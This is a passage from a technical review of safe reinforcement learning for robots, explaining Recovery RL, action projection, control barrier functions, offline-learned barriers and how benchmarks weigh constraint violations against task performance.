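$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} = \{(s,a) : Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}} = \{(s,a) : Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\},$$

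and the agent executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } (s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{if } (s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}. \end{cases}$$

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Before the agent acts, the critic and the recovery policy train on offline data that contain violations. The task policy usually starts untrained. On the two block-lifting tasks, where a random agent would rarely succeed, Thananjeyan and colleagues also gave it 1,000 transitions of successful lifting.
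2. At each time step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. The agent executes the proposal if the risk is at or below the threshold, and the recovery policy's action otherwise.
3. The agent observes the next state, the reward and the violation label, and stores two records. The record for the task policy contains the proposed action and the reward. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action and the violation label, and joins the offline data.
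4. The task policy trains on its own records, while the critic and the recovery policy train on theirs. An episode ends when the agent violates a constraint, finishes the task or runs out of time.

In the corridor, the proposed speed of 0.8 m/s falls into the recovery set, so the recovery policy takes over. The robot may well reverse and lose ground, because reversing and creeping forward both have zero risk and the recovery policy gets no reward for progress.

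The critic trains on what the two policies do together, so it estimates the risk of using them together. A fast approach can be acceptable if the recovery policy reliably brakes in time. As the recovery policy improves, more of the task policy's proposals can fall into the safe set. The critic evaluates the action as well as the state, so the agent can replace a risky action before taking it. If the critic evaluated only states, recovery would begin after the agent had reached a dangerous state.

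The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the general idea action replacement and describes the substitute as either a random action from the safe set or a failsafe action from a controller or human feedback. These methods assume a reliable way to verify that an action is safe. Recovery RL has to learn both the safety test and the substitute, so either can fail.

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether each violation happened while the recovery policy was in control, which helps to separate the two kinds of failure. In a maze and in the basic block-lifting task, more than 80% of violations happened during recovery. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, possibly because the warning came too late. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, no violations happened during recovery, so the critic had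 failed to detect the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead, which would help in the maze but not on the surgical robot.

### Why the stored action differs from the executed one

The task policy's records contain the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy acted instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. It looks like an error in the data, because the robot reversed but the record shows the proposed speed of 0.8 m/s.

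Without relabelling, the record would show that reversing moved the robot back and earned little reward, but the task policy did not propose reversing. It would learn nothing about the consequences of proposing 0.8 m/s and might still estimate a high reward for that speed. It would propose 0.8 m/s again, the recovery policy would reverse again, and the robot could go back and forth in the corridor indefinitely. With relabelling, the task policy learns that proposing 0.8 m/s in this state moves the robot backwards. A proposal of 0.5 m/s passes the test and moves the robot forwards, so it earns more. On the block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded when Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling.

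The relabelled records are accurate descriptions of a different environment, one whose dynamics include the safety mechanism:

$$P'(s'\,|\,s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s'\,|\,s,a) & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} \\ P(s'\,|\,s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}. \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of reaching the next state under the real dynamics. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the task policy in this modified environment, with no multiplier to tune. But the modified dynamics change whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes, so the usual theory for fixed environments applies only if both stay fixed after pretraining.

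The critic and the recovery policy must not use relabelled records. If they did, the critic would learn that driving at 0.8 m/s moves the robot safely away from the wall, and would soon allow it.

Some methods make the opposite choice for the task policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that an agent can treat the safety filter as an expert and store the safe action instead. It also warns that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. This applies to Recovery RL too, because its task policy trains with the recovery policy correcting its mistakes. Removing the recovery policy after training would put the task policy in an environment it has never experienced.

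### Recovery by a trained policy or by planning

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version, which needs no model of the dynamics, is a neural network that outputs an action directly and runs quickly. They trained it by following the critic's gradient towards lower risk, as in deep deterministic policy gradient, a common algorithm for continuous actions.

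The planning version learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to search for a safe sequence of actions. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat{s}_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\Big],$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+i}$ is the state that the model predicts $i$ steps ahead and $H$ is the planning horizon, between 5 and 15 steps in most of the tests. For tasks without images, the model is an ensemble of five networks. The planner samples 400 action sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest total risk, samples new sequences based on those, and repeats this for five rounds. The agent executes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again at the next step where it needs recovery.

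Both versions worked well in simulated navigation, but planning did much better at lifting blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a single underestimate can cause the trained network to choose badly, but in a plan it is only one part of a sum over several steps. The planner also compares the critic's values and doesn't need its slope. However, planning requires more computation and a second learned model, which can also be wrong. When the agent sees only images, this model has to predict a compressed version of them.

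### Making the smallest correction

A recovery policy can throw away a good deal of useful motion. The robot only needed to slow from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s, but it reversed. The least disruptive alternative is the permissible action closest to the proposal:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\tilde{a}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\tilde{a}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}.$$

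This gives exactly 0.5 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies corrections of this form, called projections, with known safety constraints instead of a learned critic. It assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe, so there is only one closest safe action. The set of actions that a neural critic rates as safe may not be convex. If a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right but must not drive straight at it, a tiny change in the proposed action can flip the closest safe action from one side to the other.

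The correction also depends heavily on the critic's accuracy near the threshold. It moves a risky action exactly to the limit, so if the critic underestimates the risk there at all, the executed action exceeds the limit. A recovery policy that minimizes risk leaves more room for error.

The correction also makes learning harder. Proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s all become 0.5 m/s and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 0.6 was closer to being acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Its effect depends on where the engineers place the correction. If they treat it as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does with its switch, the agent has to learn from experience that these proposals have the same value. If they build it into the policy as a final layer, the learning signal (the gradient) passes through the correction. In the corridor, slightly changing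 a proposal above 0.5 m/s doesn't change the executed speed, so the gradient is zero. With several action dimensions, the gradient disappears in the direction of the correction but can survive along the boundary of the safe set.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which is 0.3 m/s here. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer 0.6 m/s to 0.8 m/s, and 0.5 m/s to either. Markgraf and colleagues found in their experiments that aliasing did more harm when the correction was part of the policy, but that with suitable penalties this design matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same for both designs, so the designs differ in how easily the agent learns.

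### Control barrier functions

Control engineers usually derive the smallest correction from a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left before the system becomes unsafe. It is a smooth function $B(s)$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. Suppose the dynamics have the form $\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a$, where $\dot{s}$ is the rate at which the state changes and the action enters linearly. Then $B$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies

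$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big) + \kappa\big(B(s)\big) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$, the remaining room, changes. The function $\kappa$ increases with $B$ and is zero when $B$ is zero, so the condition lets the room shrink quickly when there is plenty and not at all at the boundary. If the system starts in the safe region and always satisfies the condition, it never leaves that region.

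In the corridor, let $B$ be the distance to a line just in front of the wall, and let $\kappa(B) = B$. If the robot is 0.5 metres from the line, the condition limits its speed to 0.5 m/s. At 0.2 metres, the limit is 0.2 m/s, so the robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the line. This choice of $B$ works only if the robot responds instantly to speed commands. A heavy robot needs a $B$ that also accounts for its braking distance. Engineers have applied barrier functions even to walking robots, but designing a barrier function by hand takes detailed knowledge of the system and becomes harder with more state variables.

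Once $B$ is available, the controller finds the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the task policy proposes. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve fast enough for real-time control.

In practice, the results depend heavily on how quickly the room may shrink. Ravula and Ramesh learned a barrier for a simulated seven-joint arm and required each planning step to keep at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the remaining room. With $\alpha = 0$, which allows no loss, the filter corrected 90.8% of steps, and the arm reached its target without a collision in only 46.8% of trials. With $\alpha = 1$, it reached the target in 99.0% of trials, but only 58.4% were free of collisions. The best setting, $\alpha = 0.2$, gave a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best version of the collision classifier. However,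 the classifier served as a penalty and the barrier as a correction, so the gain may not come from the barrier function alone.

The barrier worked much less well with randomly placed obstacles of varying size, where success never exceeded 33.0%. The arm was often in states where $B$ was already negative. A barrier keeps a system inside the safe region but is poor at guiding it back, because the rule requires very little improvement when $B$ is negative. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a state with $B = -1$ only has to improve to $-0.8$, which is still unsafe.

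### Learning a barrier from offline data

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier from recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics. They start from a graded safety function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle's surface. A yes-or-no label is not enough. The barrier should then satisfy

$$B(s_t) = \min\big\{\ell(s_t),\; \max_{a_t} B(s_{t+1})\big\}.$$

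The value of a state is thus the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. This is essentially the recursion that Xue and colleagues use in PROCO, with the sign reversed. As it stands, it also has useless solutions. A network that outputs the same very low number everywhere satisfies it perfectly. Tayal and colleagues avoid this by mixing some of $\ell(s)$ into every training target:

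$$\text{target} = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(s),\, B(s')\}.$$

The target uses the recorded next state $s'$ in place of the maximum over actions, because offline data can't show what an untried action would have done. Fitting this target with an ordinary squared error would give the average over the recorded behaviour. If the robot drove on towards the wall in nine of ten records and braked in one, the average would make the state look hopeless even though braking works.

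Tayal and colleagues therefore use an expectile loss, $|\tau - \mathbf{1}(y<0)|\,y^2$, where $y$ is the target minus the network's estimate and $\mathbf{1}(y<0)$ is 1 if $y$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ this is half the squared error. With $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose that, from some state, the data contain nine records of driving on, each leading to a barrier value of −0.1, and one of braking, leading to 0.4. Ignoring the discount, the average is −0.05, which marks the state as unsafe, while the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.15, which marks it as safe. The estimate moves towards the value of the best recorded action without evaluating an unrecorded one. If the one good outcome was luck, the barrier will be too optimistic.

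The learned barrier depends only on the state, so the controller also needs a prediction of how an action will change that state. A safety critic doesn't need this prediction because it takes the action as an input. Tayal and colleagues fit a separate dynamics model to the same data and use it only when the controller computes a correction. If no available action meets the barrier condition, the controller may violate it, with a heavy penalty in the optimisation. Tayal and colleagues report that this was rarely necessary.

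Their most detailed test uses a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle. The data came from 1,500 drives with random steering. A policy that imitated the data proposed actions, and the barrier corrected them.

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Imitation with CCBF, an earlier offline barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 |
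| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same, with the true dynamics in the correction | 99.5% | 55.9 |
| Imitation with a barrier trained through learned dynamics | 94.6% | 46.4 |

The reward rises with safety partly because the vehicle earns reward only until it collides, so this task is a poor test of how much reward an agent gives up to stay safe. Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model in the correction lowered the share of safe episodes by about one percentage point, and cutting the model's training to a quarter lowered it by another two. Using learned dynamics to train the barrier reduced safety more, which supports the decision not to use the model in that stage.

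When a boat had to avoid obstacles in a drifting current, Tayal and colleagues' method kept it safe in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 88.4% for the best alternative. They also tested the method on five simulated walking, running and swimming robots with speed limits, and report that it had the fewest violations on all five. The results depended heavily on $\tau$. For a one-legged hopping robot, the reward rose from 97 at $\tau = 0.5$ to 770 at $\tau = 0.9$, with no violations at either value. At $\tau = 0.99$ the reward fell to 527 and violations appeared, as one would expect if the barrier had started to classify actions as safe because of lucky outcomes.

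The mathematical guarantee of a barrier function holds only if the barrier and the dynamics are exact, and here both are learned approximations. Tayal and colleagues state that their barrier is not a verified certificate. The policy that supplied the proposals stayed fixed during the tests, so the results show how well the correction protects a finished policy, but not how it affects one that is still learning.

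## How are violations weighed against task performance?

A robot can avoid hitting anything by staying still, so researchers judging a restriction on risky actions have to measure both how many accidents it prevents and how much of the task the agent still completes. Their conclusion depends on how they combine the two measurements and on whether they count accidents while the agent is learning or only afterwards.

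### What to count, and when

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend reporting three numbers for each algorithm: the finished policy's task performance, such as its return or success rate; its cost, compared with a fixed budget; and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training.

Only the cost rate measures harm during learning. Suppose two robots both learn to move milk cartons without spilling any, but one toppled 500 cartons while learning and the other toppled 10. Their final policies score the same. Ray and colleagues also want the measure to cover everything the agent did, not just separate test episodes. Agents usually stop exploring during tests, so test results leave out accidents caused by exploration.

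The cost rate also has a weakness, because it falls as training goes on. If a robot topples 100 cartons in its first 10,000 steps and none after that, its cost rate is 0.01 after 10,000 steps but only 0.001 after 100,000, while its cumulative number of violations stays at 100. With either measure, a fair comparison needs the same amount of training for every method.

### A ratio of successes to violations

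Thananjeyan and colleagues combine safety and performance in a single number for Recovery RL:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.$$

Both counts start at zero when online learning begins and accumulate over all episodes. Adding one to each count avoids division by zero. Each episode adds to at most one count, because it ends at the first success or violation.

The ratio doesn't count timeouts, so it can favour overly cautious agents. Suppose one agent has 90 successes, 9 violations and 1 timeout in 100 episodes. Its ratio is 91/10, or 9.1. Another agent has 9 successes, no violations and 91 timeouts. Its ratio is 10/1, or 10, so it scores higher even though it failed at the task in 91 episodes.

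Whether that ranking is wrong depends on how bad a violation is compared with a success. If a success counts as 1 and a violation as $-w$, the bold agent scores $90 - 9w$ and the timid one scores 9, so the timid agent is better only if $w$ is above 9. A weight that high may be right for a surgical robot with delicate arms, but hardly for a robot that knocks over empty cartons. The ratio ranks the two agents the same way whatever $w$ is.

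The ratio is also very sensitive to each violation when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations has a ratio of 101, and a single violation cuts that to 50.5. A twofold difference between two careful methods can therefore result from one violation. Averaging the ratio over runs makes this worse. Two runs with 99 successes each, one without violations and one with nine, have ratios of 100 and 10. The average is 55, but the ratio for the combined runs is only 19.9.

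For these reasons, the ratio is hard to interpret without the two counts behind it. Thananjeyan and colleagues publish both counts for every task, so readers can check where a gain comes from. But they also tuned every method to maximise the ratio, so all the methods in their comparison lean towards the balance that gives a high ratio.

### How far ahead the settings look

The engineer sets the balance between safety and progress through the risk discount and the risk threshold. Together, they determine how early the critic raises the alarm. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}$, so an accurate critic flags it when

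$$\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k} > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k < \frac{\ln \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}}{\ln \gamma_{\text{risk}}}.$$

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} = 0.1$, the limit is 10.3 steps, so the critic can flag, up to 10 steps ahead, a violation that is certain to happen. The risk is 0.107 at 10 steps and 0.086 at 11. With $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} = 0.3$, the limit is 5.4 steps, so the warning comes at most 5 steps ahead. A robot that covers 10 centimetres per step and needs 70 centimetres to stop has enough room only with the first setting.

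Most violations are not certain, and for one with probability $p$, the condition becomes $p\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k} > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. The critic flags a violation with probability 0.5 up to 7 steps ahead at the lower threshold, but only up to 2 steps ahead at the higher one. At a threshold of 0.3, it never flags a violation with probability 0.3 or less, however close it is.

Two combinations of discount and risk threshold can have the same look-ahead but behave differently. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3 on one of their navigation tasks, and 0.55 and 0.05 on the surgical robot. Both settings flag an action that is certain to lead to a violation within 5 steps. But if an action has a 20% chance of causing a collision at the next step, the first setting allows it because its risk is 0.16, below the threshold of 0.3. The second setting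 blocks it because its risk is 0.11, above the threshold of 0.05.

A higher discount gives earlier warnings but can make the critic less useful. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the pretrained critic's risk estimates on maps of their navigation tasks. A higher discount made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards the obstacles, but when the discount was too high, the risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

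Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a user can control an agent's caution through the threshold alone. Their agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while random noise disturbed its movements. The direct route was a narrow bridge between two pits of lava. A longer route avoided both pits but earned less reward because it took more time. The agent took the longer route with a threshold of 0.05, but when the threshold was 0.20 it crossed the bridge consistently over several trials.

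The settings make this plausible. The risk discount for this environment was 0.65, so a 10% chance of slipping into the lava at the next step would count as a risk of 0.065, which is above the first threshold but well below the second.

The threshold thus changed the agent's behaviour in the intended direction. However, Srinivasan and colleagues compared routes, not accident rates, so the test doesn't show that an agent with a threshold of 0.20 falls in at most 20% of its attempts. They recommend choosing the discount and the threshold in the practice environment, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

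### Recovery RL's experiments

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and a physical robot. In two of the simulated tasks, a point has to move past obstacles to a goal despite random noise. In two others, it has to get through a maze, with its position as input in one task and only images in the other. In the remaining two, a robot arm has to lift a red block from among other blocks. A violation occurs if any block tilts by 15 degrees or more. In the harder version, a second arm moves in and out of the workspace, and touching it is also a violation.

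The table lists the offline data and the settings for the version with a trained recovery network. The last column, calculated from these settings using the formula above, gives the maximum number of steps in advance that an accurate critic would flag an inevitable violation.

| Task | Offline transitions | With unsafe states | $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
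| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The look-ahead is short, especially in the maze, where two steps may not be enough to turn away from a wall. This fits the finding that most violations there happened after the recovery policy had taken over. A short look-ahead is not always a problem, since Recovery RL hardly ever violated a constraint in the two open navigation tasks.

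The comparison included six other methods. One ignored safety, and one subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Three used the critic's estimate as a penalty, as described earlier: Lagrangian relaxation, risk-sensitive policy optimisation and reward-constrained policy optimisation. The sixth was Srinivasan and colleagues' combination of a penalty with rejection of risky actions. All six trained the task policy with the same basic algorithm as Recovery RL, and the last four also used the same critic, pretrained on the same data. Differences between those four and Recovery RL should therefore come from how the agent uses the critic rather than from the critic's quality.

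Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method ten times on each simulated task, with different random seeds. They report that Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the block-lifting task, though, only its planning version clearly beat the other methods.

The separate counts of successes and violations show that Recovery RL's gain mostly did not come from completing fewer tasks. The other methods tended to complete about as many, but with many more violations. On the basic block-lifting task, the planning version had both the most successes and the fewest violations. On block lifting with the moving arm, however, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method. Its ratio was higher there because it had fewer violations, so whether it was better depends on how harmful a collision is.

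Recovery RL claims a threefold gain on the physical robot, a da Vinci Research Kit. This surgical robot moves its arms by cables and is hard to control precisely. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than the alternatives. The agent that ignored safety never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions.

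This robot test provides weaker evidence than the simulations. It had only three runs per method and compared against only Lagrangian relaxation and the agent that ignored safety, so it doesn't show how a fixed penalty or the rejection method would have done on the robot. Some violation labels may also have been wrong, because they came from a neural network that detected collisions from the robot's own readings. A second task, in which the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, produced the same ranking.

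The comparison may have favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods, though they tuned the penalty weights separately. Sharing the values meant that every method trained its critic in the same way, but the best threshold for switching to a recovery policy may not be the best one for a penalty.

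Second, the ratio leaves out the violations in the offline data. Suppose two methods each have 300 successes on the basic block-lifting task, one with 10 violations and the other with 100. The first method's ratio is about nine times as high. If the 363 unsafe offline transitions also counted as violations, it would be only about 24% higher. There are good reasons to exclude them. People can stage such accidents under supervision and reuse the data for other tasks, and methods with the same offline data start on equal terms. However, the fixed penalty and the agent that ignored safety used none of these data, so leaving out the blocks toppled to collect them gives Recovery RL an advantage over those two methods.

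The offline data can include far fewer violations, since Recovery RL also performed well on this task with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000. If the smaller dataset had the same share of unsafe states, it contained only about 18. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on only one task, and a more varied environment would probably need more unsafe examples.

These examples matter, even though they may be few. Leaving out the offline training hurt results on this task far more than leaving out the online updates, so most of the value of the critic and the recovery policy came from what they learned before the agent started. Relabelling was also essential.

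When a further test on this task varied the settings, the penalty methods were quite sensitive to the penalty weight. With a fixed discount, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and still completed the task over a range of thresholds. This is a practical advantage on a physical robot, where each badly chosen setting can cause accidents before anyone discards it. The ratio leaves out those accidents because it covers only the runs with the final settings.

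### Benchmarks for finished policies

Each of these papers chose its own tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Shared benchmarks address this problem, but their main scores usually measure policies that have finished training.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds more robots and tasks to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for agents that have to respect constraints while they train. The robots, which include simulated cars and four-legged robots, reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or run. They incur costs when they enter hazardous areas, hit pillars, disturb fragile vases or exceed a speed limit.

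In Recovery RL's tasks, one violation ends the episode. In Safety-Gymnasium, costs add up during an episode, and the usual limit is 25. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is within that limit, even if it enters a hazardous area in every episode. The benchmark divides the cost by the limit, so the highest acceptable normalised cost is 1. It divides the reward by that of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that has no safety constraint.

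The amount of reward lost to improve safety varied between tasks. On the six tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lag (PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on cost) had 98% lower average cost than PPO and 45% lower average reward. Much of the lost reward was inevitable because these robots earn reward by moving fast. On the 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lag exceeded the cost limit six times.

Some of its safe results came from policies that achieved very little. A car that had to press buttons used 47% of its cost budget but earned only 1% of PPO's reward. A four-legged robot that had to reach goals incurred no cost but earned only 5% of PPO's reward. Both policies pass the safety test, so a cost score means little without the reward.

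Ji and colleagues also use a ratio, average reward divided by average cost, to compare implementations of the same algorithm. It has a similar flaw to Recovery RL's ratio. Halving the cost from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the ratio, even though both values are within the limit and, under the benchmark's rules, reducing the cost is an improvement only when it is above the limit.

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) provide DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded episodes for fully offline learning. The episodes come from 38 tasks in three simulators, including Safety-Gymnasium and a driving simulator. To produce the data, they trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms with different cost limits. They then removed episodes whose reward and cost were very similar to those of others, so that the data range from cautious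 to reckless behaviour.

DSRL's reward score compares a policy's return with the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and its cost score is again the cost divided by the limit. Liu and colleagues put safety first by comparing rewards only among policies that stay within the limit. This makes explicit how violations affect the comparison. With a limit of 10 violations, the bold agent with 90 successes and 9 violations passes and clearly beats the timid one, but with a limit of 5 it is disqualified.

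The results in the table below give reason for caution about methods that rely on a critic. Each score is an average over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks for which the paper reports detailed results.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| CDT, a sequence model | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| BCQ-Lag, with learned cost estimates | 0.41 | 2.88 |
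| CPQ, with learned cost estimates | 0.36 | 3.15 |

Imitating the safe episodes was safer than either method that learned to estimate future costs. CPQ was also erratic. On a task in which a car presses buttons, its cost was 9.66 times the limit, while in the driving simulator it had almost no cost and a reward slightly below zero. Liu and colleagues blame errors in the cost estimates. Estimates that are too low almost remove the penalty for risky behaviour, and estimates that are too high make the policy far too cautious. Small errors of this kind rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, but when there is a fixed cost limit, they can determine whether a policy is safe.

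Averages can also hide where a policy fails. A policy that imitated safe episodes had an average cost of 1.2 across three driving tasks, slightly over the limit, but its costs on the individual tasks were 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25.

Rare accidents are even harder to detect. Liu and colleagues tested each policy for 20 episodes and repeated the training with three random seeds, which makes 60 episodes for each cost limit. A policy that has an accident in 5% of its episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 60 without one. Sixty episodes are enough to rank algorithms in a simulator, but not to approve a robot for work near people.

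None of these scores measures harm during learning. In DSRL, the algorithm doesn't act while it trains. The accidents in the data happened earlier, when other agents were collecting it, and the cost score covers only the test episodes. In Safety-Gymnasium, the agent learns by trial and error, but the scores for the trained policy leave out any harm during training.

The difference can be large even between algorithms that aim for the same limit. Ji and colleagues also looked at costs during training, and found that PPO-Lag spent more of its training far above the limit, and more of it far below, than constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update. On a physical robot, the periods far above the limit would do damage that a good final policy cannot undo.

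Recovery RL and MESA use a risk measure to protect an agent that is still learning, so evaluating them requires counting violations throughout online training. Evaluating only the finished policy is not enough, because a partly trained task policy may propose actions that the finished one never would.

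## Does a risk measure still work on a new task?

Training a safety critic requires accidents, so engineers want to reuse it for other tasks. Suppose a robot has learned to push cartons to the left end of a shelf and now has to push them to the right end. The reward has changed, but the dynamics and the unsafe states are the same, because cartons topple as easily as before and a toppled carton still violates a constraint.

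### What carries over when the reward changes

The recursion that defines the risk measure depends on the violation label, the dynamics and the policy's next action, but not on the reward. A new reward can therefore change an action's true risk only by changing what the policy does afterwards.

A robot that is too close to a wall to stop will hit it under every policy, whatever its task. Control engineers call the set of all such states a backward reachable tube. The set doesn't depend on the reward, but it does depend on the dynamics, since braking takes longer on a wet floor. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) applies the term to constraints learned from demonstrations, in a setting where each task has its own reward and all tasks share one true constraint.

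In most other states, the risk depends on the policy. In the corridor example, the robot took one step towards the wall and then turned back nine times in ten, which gave that step a risk of 0.064. Suppose the robot's new goal is close to the wall, so it turns back only half the time. The true risk of the step is now $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. A critic from the old task still outputs 0.064, so an agent with a risk threshold of 0.1 may take the step.

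This error does little harm if the critic also checks the next action. Driving into the wall from one step away has a risk of 0.8 under either policy, so the agent can still block that action. The old estimate becomes dangerous when waiting until the next step to intervene is too late, for example because the robot now arrives too fast to brake.

If the old policy never drove that fast, the critic also has no data to correct its estimates at those speeds. The same is true of the right end of the shelf if the robot has only worked at the left end. So even when the dynamics and the unsafe states stay the same, a risk measure transfers only if the earlier data covers the states and actions that the new task calls for.

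### Pretraining where failures do little harm

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their method, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), for this kind of transfer. It trains first on a practice task where failures are tolerable, then on the target task where they are not.

The SQRL agent collects its own experience in both phases and has accidents in the first. It doesn't learn from a fixed dataset or records of past incidents. Srinivasan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that a critic can transfer to a new task, but they don't test whether this works when the critic is trained on data someone else collected.

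During pretraining, the agent alternates between two kinds of data collection. It first acts without restriction and trains its task policy on everything it has experienced so far. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards the policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task, so the agent tries many things, including unsafe ones. It then runs several episodes in which the critic blocks actions above the threshold. These episodes go into a separate, smaller store, and the critic trains only on them.

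The critic trains on a separate store of recent episodes because data from early, reckless policies would make it more pessimistic. In the recent episodes, the critic already restricts the agent's actions, so the agent behaves more as it will on the target task. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, training the critic on recent episodes reduced falls during pretraining on average. It also led to much higher reward on the target task, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

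In the restricted episodes, the agent looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. These actions are the most informative about where the boundary lies. If the critic's risk estimate for an action is 0.09 and the robot keeps falling after taking it, training soon raises the estimate.

In theory, the critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the restricted policy. In the implementation, Srinivasan and colleagues instead compute the training target with a next action drawn from the unrestricted policy. They found that early in training the critic predicts failure for most actions, so it rejects nearly all of them, including safe ones that would earn reward. Using the unrestricted policy avoids this problem, but that policy takes more risks, so the estimates are probably somewhat higher than in the theory.

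In the second phase, the agent starts from the pretrained policy and receives the new reward. It rejects risky actions as before, with an added penalty on estimated risk. Fine-tuning updates the policy but not the critic, so any errors the critic learned during pretraining remain on the target task.

The usual settings were a risk discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, at which an accurate critic flags an inevitable violation up to 6 steps ahead. This short look-ahead helps with transfer to a new task. A violation seven or more steps away adds at most $0.7^7$, or about 0.08, to the estimate, so it hardly matters if the old and new policies behave differently by then. However, the critic warns only a few steps before a violation, while an episode with the four-legged robot lasts up to 500 steps.

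### How SQRL did on its target tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains. The first was the map with the narrow bridge between two lava pits. In the second, a four-legged robot called the Minitaur had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube, and dropping it was a violation. The hand had practised turning the cube by 90 degrees, and the target task added another 45 degrees.

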